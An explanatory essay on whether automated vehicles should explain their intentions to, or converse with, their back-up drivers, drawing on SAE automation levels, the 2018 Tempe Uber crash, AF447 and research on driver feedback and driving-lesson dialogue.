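# Should an automated vehicle explain its intentions to its back-up driver?

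## The back-up driver's job and how attention to it fails

Many automated vehicles still carry a back-up driver, who lets the vehicle drive but must take over when it fails or requests help. Should the vehicle explain aloud what it has detected and what it is about to do, so that the driver stays ready? If so, should it do this in a conversation?

The question arises because back-up drivers become inattentive. This happens in both test vehicles and ordinary cars, and to people with weeks of training as well as those with none. How much attention is required of them depends on which kind of back-up driver they are.

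### Three kinds of back-up driver

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A level describes how a system is designed to split the work between person and machine, not how well the system drives.

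At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed. At Level 2 it controls both, while an ordinary driver, called the supervising driver here, watches the road and corrects the car when necessary. Some Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, have a hands-free mode, but the supervising driver must still keep watching. Supervising drivers have to notice both hazards and the system's failures to deal with them. A Level 2 system responds to only some of the objects and events that matter, so the road may not be clear even when the system does not react. By the test in *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, anyone who has to pay attention is still driving.

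At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within certain limits, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat becomes a fallback-ready user, who may look away but must notice a takeover request, the vehicle's call to change from automated to manual control. SAE International gives the example of a traffic-jam system that comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle. The system issues the request, and the user steers around the wreckage. The standard guarantees only that the system will keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Fallback-ready users also have a second duty that is easy to overlook. They must be receptive to failures in the vehicle itself, according to the list of user roles that Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces.

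From Level 4 upwards, the system provides its own fallback and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop, so in normal service nobody on board has to be ready to take over. While such a system is being tested, its developer may employ a safety operator to watch it. The system does all the driving, as at Level 3 or above, but the operator must watch as constantly as any supervising driver, because the system is being tested to find out where it fails.

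SAE International says its levels describe what the design expects of each party, whether or not they do it. It says a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it".

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. This is partly because failures are rare. Vigilance, the capacity to keep looking out for a rare signal, tends to fall when the signal does not come, and people detect failures less well in systems that seldom fail. The NTSB calls the resulting poor monitoring "automation complacency". Researchers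 and investigators have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Making an automated system more reliable therefore tends to make its human back-up slightly worse at monitoring it.

Trust grows at the same time, and reasonably so, since every uneventful trip is evidence that the system works. Calibrated trust (trust that matches how reliable the system is) should be high when failures are rare. But a back-up driver also needs some idea of where the rare failures are likely to occur, and they learn almost nothing about that from a long run of good trips.

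That knowledge is part of the driver's mental model, their beliefs about what the system can, cannot and will do. A misleading product name can be enough to give a driver the wrong model. Tesla used to sell its driver-assistance software as Full Self-Driving. Experts and regulators complained that the name misled people, because the software still needs a driver who watches the road throughout and can step in at any moment (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). Tesla later added "(Supervised)" to the name.

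Drivers lose situation awareness when their attention drifts. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters around the vehicle, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A driver who has lost too much of it to act on the situation is out of the loop. Looking up again only begins to restore it, because the driver sees a shape on the road at once but still has to work out what it is and where it will be in two seconds.

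A back-up driver can be out of the loop without being sleepy. Alertness means being awake and responsive, whatever the driver is attending to, while engagement means having eyes and mind on the driving task and being ready to act. Someone absorbed in a film may be alert but not engaged, so a measure that keeps back-up drivers awake does not by itself keep them engaged.

Two recent crashes show ordinary drivers failing at the task. In February 2024, a Ford in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary Honda at almost 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Investigators found no record that either the Ford or its driver braked or steered before the impact. Moments earlier, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The Ford's driver had been repeatedly looking at the infotainment system, with only minimal glances at the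 road, and the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes the failure partly to overreliance on the automation. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Ford in the same mode hit two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. The NTSB again found overreliance, along with probable phone use, but this crash is less clear evidence about attention because the driver was also speeding and impaired by alcohol.

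### The Tempe crash from the driver's seat

The best-documented failure of a back-up driver happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo fitted with an experimental driving system by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at a spot without a crosswalk. The system was in control of the car, with a safety operator behind the wheel.

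Uber's procedures required her to monitor both the road and the system, and to intervene in an emergency. She had to keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. She also had to report anything unusual, outside or in the system's behaviour, by tapping a tablet on the centre console. She knew the route well. She had completed the 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's test fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The crash happened on her second lap that night.

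She was also alone. When she began her training, each test vehicle carried one person in the driver's seat to watch the road and another beside them to note events on a laptop. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, about five months before the crash. The tablet had made note-taking simpler, and with one operator per vehicle the company could run more vehicles. According to the NTSB's analysis, the change removed a second chance to spot a hazard and a person whose presence reminded the operator of her responsibilities. The remaining operator had more to do, including a task that took her eyes off the road.

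She often looked away from the road, but not because of the tablet. Her phone was streaming a television show for the entire trip. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for nearly eleven of the 31.5 minutes (34 percent) that the vehicle was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction.

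*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, gives different figures. It was written before the final report was out and relied on police figures reported in the press. By that count, the driver looked down 204 times, had her eyes off the road for 6 minutes 47 seconds, and last looked up about half a second before the impact. The NTSB's later analysis puts that last look up at about one second before. Either way, she looked up too late, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

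An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. The street lights were working well enough, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that someone watching the road would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time, even allowing for drivers coming out of a bend not usually scanning beyond their own lane.

Nothing in the car called the operator's attention back to the road while that time ran out. The sensors had picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before. It then held back from braking for one second, by design. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, and they wanted an interval in which the software could check the hazard or the operator could take control. No alert told her that this interval had begun. A sound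 did come 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the system started a gradual slowdown. (Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which would otherwise have been a separate source of help.)

An alert 1.2 seconds before the crash seems unlikely to have saved Herzberg. About nineteen minutes earlier, the system had signalled to the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later. That was a routine takeover, and she might have been quicker in an emergency, but three seconds is well over twice the time that was left when the software registered the danger. A useful message would have had to come sooner, while the system was still tracking an object it could not classify.

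The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate means of dealing with automation complacency. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department supervised the testing too loosely.

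One could read the Tempe case as plain misconduct. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and treated it as grounds for dismissal, and the NTSB describes the 26.5-second look as a clear example of deliberate distraction. If misconduct were the full explanation, we could learn little from the case about vigilance and even less about explanations, because a person who has decided to watch television has not simply let their attention drift.

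Several facts count against that reading. The operator had been through at least three weeks of training, including practice on a closed course with motorised dummies in place of pedestrians. Investigators found no sign of fatigue and ruled out lack of knowledge of the system as a factor, so a wrong mental model was probably not the cause either. A few months earlier Uber had rewarded her for her performance. She was also not the only operator to break the phone rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators doing so, through video checks that were infrequent and mostly followed a report of a possible infraction. The number it missed is unknown. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed this operator's videos. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which makes her phone use partly a symptom of a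 job that left her with attention to spare.

Stanton and colleagues go further, arguing that collisions do not result from any single point of failure. They mapped 19 parties with some influence on the crash, from the operator up to the bodies that set international standards, and 39 decisions, actions and events that led to it. The NTSB still puts the operator's failure first. For vehicle design, this difference in emphasis matters less than the point the two accounts share, which is that replacing an inattentive operator leaves the next one on the same loop with just as little to do.

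### Explaining and conversing

One way to change the back-up driver's job is to change what the vehicle tells them. An explanation here is a message about what the vehicle is doing or will do, why, or both, such as "Slowing for someone in the road." The driver doesn't need to reply to it, whereas in a conversation they may have to answer, ask questions or describe what they see.

One-way explanations and conversation are often proposed together, but they are meant to help in different ways. A one-way explanation has to help by supplying information, which might restore some situation awareness or correct a mental model if the driver listens and the information is true. A conversation also supplies information, but its advocates expect that taking part will keep the driver engaged too. The effort of taking part could just as well draw attention away from the road. Evidence that drivers benefit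 from hearing what the car is about to do therefore does not show that they should talk with it.

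## The case for a vehicle that says what it is about to do

The argument for explanation is older than automated cars. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that the real trouble with automation in aircraft and other high-risk industries is that it gives its human supervisors too little feedback, though people blame accidents on too much automation. An autopilot can correct a growing fault so smoothly that nobody notices it. When the fault becomes too large for the autopilot to correct, the crew suddenly have to fly a badly unbalanced aircraft without knowing what is wrong.

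In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. This would normally have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it could do no more. The crew then had no time to work out the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control, and it was severely damaged.

Norman then imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. To the captain, the flying is just as "automated" as before. But a first officer who had to keep increasing the correction would probably have mentioned it ("I seem to be correcting this thing more and more"), and the captain would have started looking for the reason.

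A crew reported something close to this in 1987. Their second officer noticed the fuel falling in one tank while he was feeding all the engines from another, and he mentioned it although he didn't know the cause. The captain sent him to look at the wing, and then saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the autopilot had been silently holding the aircraft level. Any of the three crew members could have seen the wheel turning earlier, but none did. Norman later joined an informal re-run in a simulator, where the second officer missed the wheel again despite having read the accident report. Having the information in view was not enough to alert the crew until someone commented on what he saw.

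Norman also explains that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. An engineer building a device to keep a plane level has finished the job once the plane stays level, even if the device gives the pilots no feedback.

### The chatty co-driver

Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, applies Norman's argument to cars. Suppose a tyre is losing air and the car pulls to one side. If the steering wheel has no mechanical link to the road wheels, the system could countersteer without moving the steering wheel. A driver who then took over would feel the car swerve the moment the countersteering stopped.

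Eriksson's remedy, developed with Neville Stanton, is a "chatty co-driver", automation that behaves like a good human co-pilot by telling the driver what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. It might also report what its sensors have picked up, so that the driver learns the sensors' limits. These reports are meant to keep the driver's mental model correct, so that the driver is not surprised when taking over.

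A co-driver that talks needs some rule for what to say, and Eriksson takes one from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) says that people in conversation generally expect each other to cooperate. He groups these expectations, or maxims, under four headings: quantity, quality, relation and manner. The table uses invented messages to apply the maxims to a car that is about to move left because its lane is closed ahead.

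| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | A message that keeps it | A message that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Say as much as the purpose requires, and no more | "Lane closed ahead. Moving left." | "Changing course." |
| Quality | Don't say what you believe is false or lack adequate evidence for | "Can't tell whether the left lane is clear." | "The left lane is clear," while a lorry blocks the sensors' view of it |
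| Relation | Be relevant | "Van coming up fast on the left." | "You will arrive at 6.40," in the middle of the merge |
| Manner | Be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly | "Take the wheel now." | "Lateral control may shortly be subject to limitation." |

Grice was unsure about the rule against saying too much, since extra information might only waste time. But a driver may not have time to waste, and extra information can also confuse people or make them look for a significance it doesn't have.

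The maxims can also conflict when a speaker cannot say enough without going beyond the evidence. Uber's software was in roughly this position in Tempe before it registered an emergency. The message "Pedestrian ahead" would have claimed too much, but saying nothing left the operator uninformed. Eriksson's design proposals suggest resolving this by presenting unreliable information and making clear that it is unreliable. A message such as "Something in the road, can't tell what" would have satisfied both maxims.

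Silence can mislead too, because people draw conclusions from what a partner leaves out. Eriksson's example is Comair flight 3272, which crashed near Detroit in 1997. Ice on the wings was steepening a left turn, and the autopilot was countering the roll. The autopilot could command a bank of no more than 25 degrees, but no alarm sounded when the aircraft passed that angle. At 45 degrees the autopilot disconnected, several alarms went off together, and within about two seconds the aircraft had rolled to 140 degrees. Eriksson counts the missing warning as a breach of quality as well as quantity, because its absence implied that everything was working normally.

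### What the maxims find in the loss of AF447

*When communication breaks down or what was that?* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2015) applies the maxims most fully to Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. It uses an air crash because highly automated cars were not yet on sale, so there were no detailed investigations of their failures.

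The probes that measure airspeed froze over, probably all of them. The autopilot disconnected with an alarm and the aircraft rolled to the right. One pilot took the controls while the other looked for the cause on the screen that lists faults and remedies. The screen showed nothing about the probes. Its only message about speed gave a maximum of Mach 0.82, which a pilot could misread as a sign that the aircraft was going too fast. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, which would have been a protective response if the aircraft had been going too fast.

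Eriksson and Stanton find that this handover broke all four maxims. The screen gave too little information because it left out the probes (quantity). It also suggested excessive speed without evidence (quality), and this suggestion was irrelevant to the real problem (relation) and ambiguous (manner).

Five seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning sounded, meaning that the wings were close to losing lift. Eriksson and Stanton judge that it followed the maxims at first, being brief, clear and relevant. It still seems to have startled the crew, and one of them asked what it was. It stopped about three seconds later, although the pilot was still holding the nose up. The frozen probes were now giving speeds below 60 knots, and the designers had made the system ignore its stall readings at such speeds to prevent false alarms. By stopping, the warning implied that the danger had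 passed. The aircraft had also switched to a mode in which its computers no longer prevented a stall. The screen showed this change correctly but did not explain its consequences, and the pilots did not grasp them. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The analysis is better at classifying the faults than at showing what would have saved the flight. Eriksson and Stanton think the crew could have recovered with the right messages, which is plausible, but they knew how the flight had ended and did not test better messages with other crews. The maxims also overlap, so a single line about Mach 0.82 violates three of them.

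The stall warning failed because frozen probes fed it false speeds. A talking co-driver that relied on the same probes would have received the same false speeds, however well it followed the maxim of manner.

Eriksson also points out that the pilots had practised for rare emergencies and still failed, whereas drivers can buy an automated car and use it with no extra training. This suggests that drivers need more help than pilots, but also that they will benefit less from the help they get. They will usually have only seconds to use it, while the crew of AF447 had minutes.

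### Why not tell the driver everything?

A vehicle that explains its intentions may talk too much. Norman noticed that attempts at feedback tended to irritate people as much as they informed them, and warned against building a nagging "back-seat driver". Norman also admitted that nobody yet knew how to give feedback well.

In *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, Carsten and Martens (2018) give six principles for the interface between driver and car. The interface should help the driver understand what the automation can do and whether it is doing it, encourage calibrated trust, prompt the right amount of attention and intervention, keep surprises to a minimum, spare the driver uncertainty and stress, and be easy to use. To prevent surprises, they want the system to be observable (the driver can tell what state it is in), predictable (the driver can tell whether it will cope)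 and directable (driver and system can each influence the other), and to give information early enough for the driver to act on it.

Stating its intentions does not require a car to report everything it does. Carsten and Martens hold that a car cannot do that, or report how each sensor is performing, without overloading the driver. They also reject the assumption that drivers want to hear about every level of the driving task. Their example is a Tesla screen that showed drivers the lane markings and surrounding vehicles the car had detected. But a supervising driver needs to know what the car has missed, and can only find out by looking at the screen and comparing it with the road. They conclude that such a display is better for building trust than for preparing someone to intervene.

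They would therefore give supervising drivers very little information, preferably on a head-up display in the line of sight, with a sound whenever the automation switches off. Fallback-ready users could see more of what the car detects and is about to do. When a takeover is coming, the car should tell them that it cannot handle the situation, give the reason and count down to the moment they must be in control.

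Carsten and Martens have a more basic objection to the chatty co-driver than the risk that it annoys people. They want drivers to act on skill or simple rules wherever possible, because working a problem out from first principles is slow. In their words, "reflexes are to be preferred over reflection". A spoken reason gives the driver something to reflect on, which may be welcome a minute before a difficult junction but not when the driver has two seconds to brake.

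*Explainability in Automated Driving* (2026), by Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, proposes that the car explain only what the driver has not seen or did not expect, which would cut most of the messages. When the car slows for a pedestrian, a message is redundant if the driver has already spotted the pedestrian, but could be critical to safety if not. A camera that follows the driver's gaze would let the car tell the two cases apart. The car would also explain things that the driver has seen but may struggle to make sense of, such as a mattress on a motorway.

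This is probably the best answer to the objection that the vehicle would talk too much, but it is still a proposal and has an obvious weakness. A driver who is thinking about something else can look straight at a pedestrian without noticing them, and a system that relied on gaze alone would then stay silent when it should speak.

### The designer's choices

Anyone designing an explanation has to decide what it contains, when and how often the vehicle gives it, and in what form. The case for explanation implies a testable claim about each of these choices.

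Drivers can feel a car slowing, so a message that only names the action adds little unless it comes beforehand. If the message gives a reason, drivers can check it against what they see on the road. For example, if the car says it is braking for a person and the road is empty, the driver learns that its sensors may be wrong. Messages that give both the action and the reason should therefore produce the best understanding when drivers have time to take them in. When they don't, the maxim of quantity, which is to say no more than is needed, favours a bare instruction.

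An explanation given after the car acts can improve the driver's mental model for the future, but it comes too late to help with that action. If the argument is right, messages given before the car acts should help more with takeovers. But a car can only announce what it has planned, so it can give notice of a lane change and not of an emergency that it recognizes as late as Uber's software did in Tempe.

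Advocates disagree about whether the vehicle should announce every manoeuvre or only uncertain ones. Norman wanted continual feedback, while the maxims of quantity and relation imply that the vehicle should speak only when the driver needs to know something. Selective messages should be less tiring and get more attention, but they require the system to recognise its own uncertainty, so the driver will get no message when the system is confidently wrong.

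Regular messages are useful partly because their absence can be informative. Norman describes a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack. The first officer called out that the approach was too low and got no reply. The captain hardly ever replied, so the first officer had no reason to take the silence as a sign that something was wrong. A car that normally mentions each pedestrian might alert its driver by failing to mention one, if the driver was still listening closely enough to notice.

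Speech can reach drivers who are looking elsewhere, and it doesn't draw their eyes from the road. But it is gone once spoken, and some people will find it tiring. Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel (2024), in *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a mother and son in an automated taxi. The son enjoys hearing why the car is changing lanes, but the talk gives his mother a headache, so she switches it to text. A display stays available, but somebody has to look at it, and people can easily miss it, as they missed the control wheel in the fuel-leak case. Eriksson would use sound, sight and touch together for urgent signals and a display alone for the rest. On this view, speech should help most when something changes, and a display when the driver wants to check a lasting state, such as whether the car is steering.

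### From message to intervention

For an explanation to prevent a crash, the driver has to hear it, correct their mental model, use that model to foresee a failure and intervene in time. Kaufman and colleagues propose a similar theoretical chain for passengers, in which information helps people judge when to trust the vehicle, and that judgement supports safe travel. The fuel leak is the closest example here of the whole chain working in practice, but it had advantages that a car may lack. A person was reporting a gauge reading that didn't fit, rather than a machine describing its own decisions, and there was time to send someone to look out of a window.

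All four links need evidence from drivers. On the first link, a driver absorbed in a television show may not take in a spoken message, and one who has heard hundreds of correct messages may stop listening. Drivers would then have trouble staying attentive to the messages, as they do to the road. Although Norman argues for feedback, in a later essay on automated cars he cites complacency as a reason not to rely on a trained driver ready to take over.

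The second link requires explanations to improve the calibration of drivers' trust, not just make drivers feel well informed. A fluent explanation could raise trust without making it better calibrated, which is what Carsten and Martens fear detailed displays might do. Experiments therefore have to test whether drivers can say what the car will and won't handle, as well as whether they like the explanations.

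The third link looks the weakest. A car can explain what it has detected and decided, but many dangerous failures begin with something it has not detected. A message such as "Road clear, continuing" would then make matters worse. An explanation can still help a driver who compares it with the road and spots the mismatch, but that driver is already engaged.

For the fourth link, Eriksson does cite a measurement by Beller and colleagues, who found that drivers given feedback about the automation's reliability responded to a failure 1.1 seconds faster on average. At 70 mph a car covers about 34 metres in that time, so the gain matters. But the feedback was about the automation's reliability, not its upcoming manoeuvres or the reasons for them. Eriksson acknowledges that the effect of the maxims on coordination between people and machines had "yet to be explored".

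A fallback-ready user can skip the third link when the car announces that it needs help. The explanation then has to rebuild situation awareness quickly. Sester, Vollrath and Cheng (2021), in *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication*, propose a "friendly co-driver" that would at that moment direct the driver's attention to the vehicle in front and then, for example, to a car approaching fast from behind. They offer this as a hypothesis, and have yet to establish which objects a driver needs to know about and whether to present them separately or as a sequence of things to do. Supervising drivers and safety operators cannot count on the car to announce that it needs help.

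## The case for a conversation modelled on teaching a learner driver

In a driving lesson, the instructor is something like a back-up driver, watching the learner and ready to brake, and the two talk for most of the way. If an automated vehicle worked like this, its back-up driver would listen to its announcements, but would also answer it, question it and sometimes correct it.

The vehicle could be either the learner or the instructor. As the learner, it tells the human what it has detected and what it intends to do, and the human checks and corrects it. This suits a safety operator, whose job is to find out where the system fails. As the instructor, the vehicle teaches a human who is new to supervising. This suits someone who has just bought a car with Level 2 or Level 3 automation. Even after thirty years of driving, they may not know what the system can handle or when to step in.

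A vehicle in the learner's role must be able to use the back-up driver's corrections, while one in the instructor's role must have enough information about its own weaknesses to teach the driver about them.

### Where the idea came from

It is unclear who first proposed the driving lesson as a model for back-up drivers. The most similar idea is the chatty co-driver, from Neville Stanton's group at the University of Southampton. Stanton called for "a chatty co-pilot, not a silent auto-pilot" in an article for The Conversation (2015), almost three years before the Tempe crash. The University of Southampton's *We're making driverless cars safer* (2017) reports the group's finding that continuous feedback of this kind can improve drivers' awareness of what the car is detecting. Stanton repeated the recommendation in *Drivers' Reactions to Automated Vehicles* (2020), a talk that covered the Tempe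 crash and several fatal Tesla crashes.

But a co-pilot is a qualified colleague who doesn't need correcting every few minutes. Stanton and colleagues borrowed from the driving-school car when they drew up 21 possible recommendations from the Tempe crash. They proposed dual controls and two testers who regularly swapped tasks, but did not recommend that the car speak.

The Southampton group later moved closer to conversation. The University of Southampton's *HI:DAV* describes a project with the University of Cambridge and Jaguar Land Rover on how Level 3 cars should hand over control. It mainly reports that drivers who could customise the handover interface took over faster on average, although their times varied more. *An evaluation of inclusive dialogue-based interfaces for the takeover of control* (2018), by a team including Brown, Revell and Stanton, tested spoken exchanges in a simulator.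 It compared a countdown before the takeover with dialogue in which the car either asked the driver for information about the drive or had the driver repeat it.

Clark (2020), in *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, argues that the driver and an automated assistant should pass messages to each other as "co-drivers". The work drew on how people hand over to one another, including at shift changes in high-risk jobs, and *Handover Communication in Automated Vehicles* studied spoken handovers between two human drivers. Clark also ran workshops in which learner, intermediate and advanced drivers designed their own handovers. However, this model is based on one competent driver briefing another, and a driving instructor does more than receive a briefing.

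The idea of the vehicle as instructor has a clearer origin in *Designing a naturalistic in-car tutor system* (2019). Researchers at the University of Twente filmed ordinary driving lessons to design a tutor for people new to partially automated cars. They found that instructors adapted their feedback to the student and the traffic, set tasks to suit the student, and used body movements to correct students or ask for an action. This early analysis offered suggestions for a tutor but did not test one.

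No published experiment appears to have compared back-up drivers who supervise a vehicle through a driving-lesson conversation with those who get silence or one-way messages. For now, the case rests on how driving lessons work and on evidence about parts of the idea.

### What instructors say, and when they stop talking

The South Australian Government's *Supervising driver tips*, written for parents and others who sit beside learners, recommends giving directions that state first the place, then the condition, then the action, as in "At the next street, when there's a safe gap, turn left". Giving the direction early allows the learner time to think ahead and ask questions. The wording also leaves the learner to judge the gap.

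The same advice recommends commentary driving, in which both people describe what is happening inside and outside the car. *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues, 2022) defines it as drivers saying aloud their observations, assessments and intentions. This shows an instructor things that the learner's steering doesn't. If the learner describes the traffic lights and the bus but not the cyclist, the instructor can ask about the cyclist before the car gets there. A hazard question such as "What might that van do?" serves the same purpose when the learner has gone quiet.

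Feedback in a lesson is short and tied to a particular event. The South Australian advice is to tell a learner that they should have slowed for the last bend because the view was limited, rather than to tell them to drive smoothly. According to the same advice, too much feedback can confuse a learner, and longer explanations should wait until the learner has parked.

In an emergency, the instructor may have no time to say anything. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Brad Templeton recalls that he swerved as a learner when a car passed very close, and the instructor used the second brake pedal. Human teaching is therefore already consistent with part of Carsten and Martens's objection to spoken reasons, namely that people need reflexes when time is short.

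Omeiza and colleagues say that speaking their thoughts makes both learners and experts more aware of their surroundings, but they do not test this. They recorded an instructor's commentary in a research car in a city, as a model for commentary that a machine could generate. A proper test of whether commentary improves hazard spotting would train some learners in it and not others, then compare how quickly each group responded to hazards some weeks later. It would also have to measure responses during the commentary, because people could learn from the exercise and still react more slowly while talking.

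Even if describing the scene aloud clearly sharpened attention, it would do so for the person talking, and a driver who only listened to the vehicle's commentary would get none of that benefit. The driver would have to do some of the describing, which is probably the best reason to want a conversation rather than a better set of announcements.

### One junction, with the roles swapped

A car in Britain is waiting to turn right, across oncoming traffic, into a side road where a parked van hides part of the pavement.

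When the vehicle is the learner, it begins by saying, "Turning right after the red car. Side road clear." The back-up driver looks across and asks, "What about behind the van?" The vehicle answers, "No view behind the van." "There's a woman there, and she's about to cross," says the driver. "Wait for her." The vehicle replies, "Waiting for a pedestrian by the van." It turns once she has crossed.

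"Side road clear" was a stronger claim than the sensors could support, and only a question revealed this. The vehicle's last reply also matters, because it tells the driver that the vehicle received the correction. The exchange up to that reply takes about 15 seconds at an ordinary speaking rate, which works here because the car is standing still. At 30 mph, a car would cover about 200 metres in that time.

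With the vehicle as instructor, the conversation starts earlier, as the car slows for the junction. "Right turn ahead," it says. "Where might someone step out?" "Behind that van," says the driver. "Yes. The sensors can't see behind it either. Be ready to brake." The driver covers the brake pedal, sees the woman as the car starts to turn, and brakes. Once parked, the vehicle adds, "You braked after the turn had started. If you see someone the car hasn't mentioned, brake straight away."

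An instructor who asks a question usually knows the answer. This vehicle can detect that its view is blocked and ask a good question about the van, but it can't reliably check the answer. If the driver had said, "There's a woman by the van," and the vehicle had checked this against its own sensor data, it would have told the driver that she wasn't there. A vehicle that teaches must slow down when the driver reports something its sensors haven't detected, and it must never mark such an answer wrong.

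### What a reply adds

A driver can ignore an announcement, but a well-chosen question is hard to answer without looking. Clark, Stanton and Revell found that spoken guidance during handovers was highly correlated with drivers looking at the displays that held the matching information. This is encouraging, although it concerns looking at displays rather than at the road. A driver may answer "Is it clear?" with an automatic yes, but has to look in the mirror to answer "What's behind us?", and the vehicle can check that answer against its rear sensors. Unlike a one-way message, such a question can show that the driver may be out of the loop, if the answer is wrong or missing.

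Questions can also expose a false belief that good driving hides. Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026) describes a track test in which a safety driver thought the car was stopping because it had recognised a cyclist. Its planned path would have hit the cyclist, and only the emergency braking was stopping it. The driver learned this only from the system's explanation. A driver who didn't wonder why the car had stopped might have kept the false belief when driving on a public road. If the vehicle had asked "Why did we stop?", the driver's answer would have revealed the mistake.

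One of the drives in Stanton's talk shows what is missing when only the human speaks. A driver was thinking aloud in a Mercedes that was controlling itself on a fast road. The driver mentioned a plan to overtake a lorry, indicated and checked behind. Then the car sped up. The driver feared a crash, braked, and said afterwards that the car "would have ploughed into that lorry". The driver's commentary was good, covering both observation and intention, but the car gave none. If it had announced that it was about to speed up, the driver could have objected first.

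Presenting the car as a learner might also change what people expect of it. An instructor is in the car because the learner will make mistakes, so a remark such as "Not sure about this gap" sounds normal from a learner but would sound like a fault in a product called Full Self-Driving. The learner's role could therefore keep the driver's trust closer to the system's real reliability, at least until the driver had heard it be right a few hundred times. However, a manufacturer may be reluctant to market its car as a learner.

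Malleable attentional resources theory, which Stanton developed with Mark Young, gives a further reason for conversation. According to the theory, people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of them. A sudden emergency can then demand more attention than the driver has available, even though the same driver would have coped if they had been busy all along. On this theory, a conversation would keep more capacity available by raising the demand on the driver. But the theory mainly concerns how much attention people have, rather than where they direct it, and talking could use up all the extra capacity it creates.

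### Can the vehicle use a correction?

A learner driver who hears "Wait for her" finds the woman and stops. For a vehicle to do the same, its software must transcribe the speech and match "her" to a place in the sensor data, even if the sensors show nobody there. The path-planning software must then apply a new limit, such as staying out of the side road. The vehicle should confirm that it is waiting only after that limit is in place.

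The dangerous failure would be a fluent reply that did not reflect what the car was about to do. If the speech software said "Waiting" but the planner had never received the instruction, the driver would relax just as the car pulled out. Silence would be safer, because the driver would then know to brake.

Researchers have already built driving models that take a short instruction in words alongside the camera images. Other systems infer the driver's plan from steering and pedal movements, then choose between that plan and the vehicle's own or blend the two. In an emergency, a pedal works better than words, which is why driving instructors have one.

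A vehicle can also obey advice without learning from it. It may wait for a pedestrian because the driver told it to, then fail to wait in the same situation the next day. To learn, it would have to store the correction and change how it drives, and one driver's mistaken advice could then make its driving worse. A company testing vehicles can have engineers review each correction before it goes into the software. An ordinary owner has no engineers to review corrections, and would need some sign that the corrections were having any effect.

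Drivers will also give bad advice in the moment. A sensible rule might be for the vehicle to obey "wait" at once but act on "go" only if its own sensors show a gap. This resembles the South Australian wording, where the learner still has to find the safe gap. However, a mistaken "wait" on a motorway can cause an unnecessary stop and a rear-end crash.

### How far a car resembles a learner

Templeton says a safety driver's job is very much like a driving instructor's, but a bit harder because it goes on for so long. A safety driver may also have far less to correct. A learner may need help every few minutes. Templeton reports that in about 2018, Uber's test cars needed it about every 13 miles, while Google's had at one point reached 80,000 miles between interventions. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have to correct a Google car once in eight years. The lesson model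 therefore fits a poor system much better than a good one. Even in Uber's car, which needed correcting about once a lap on the Tempe loop, the operator did not keep watching.

The most important difference from teaching a learner seems to be that an automated vehicle rarely fails. Designers can partly make up for this by having the vehicle ask the driver about hazards when nothing has gone wrong, as instructors do with good pupils. This would give the driver a regular task, but failures would be just as rare, and drivers may come to treat the questions as a quiz to get through.

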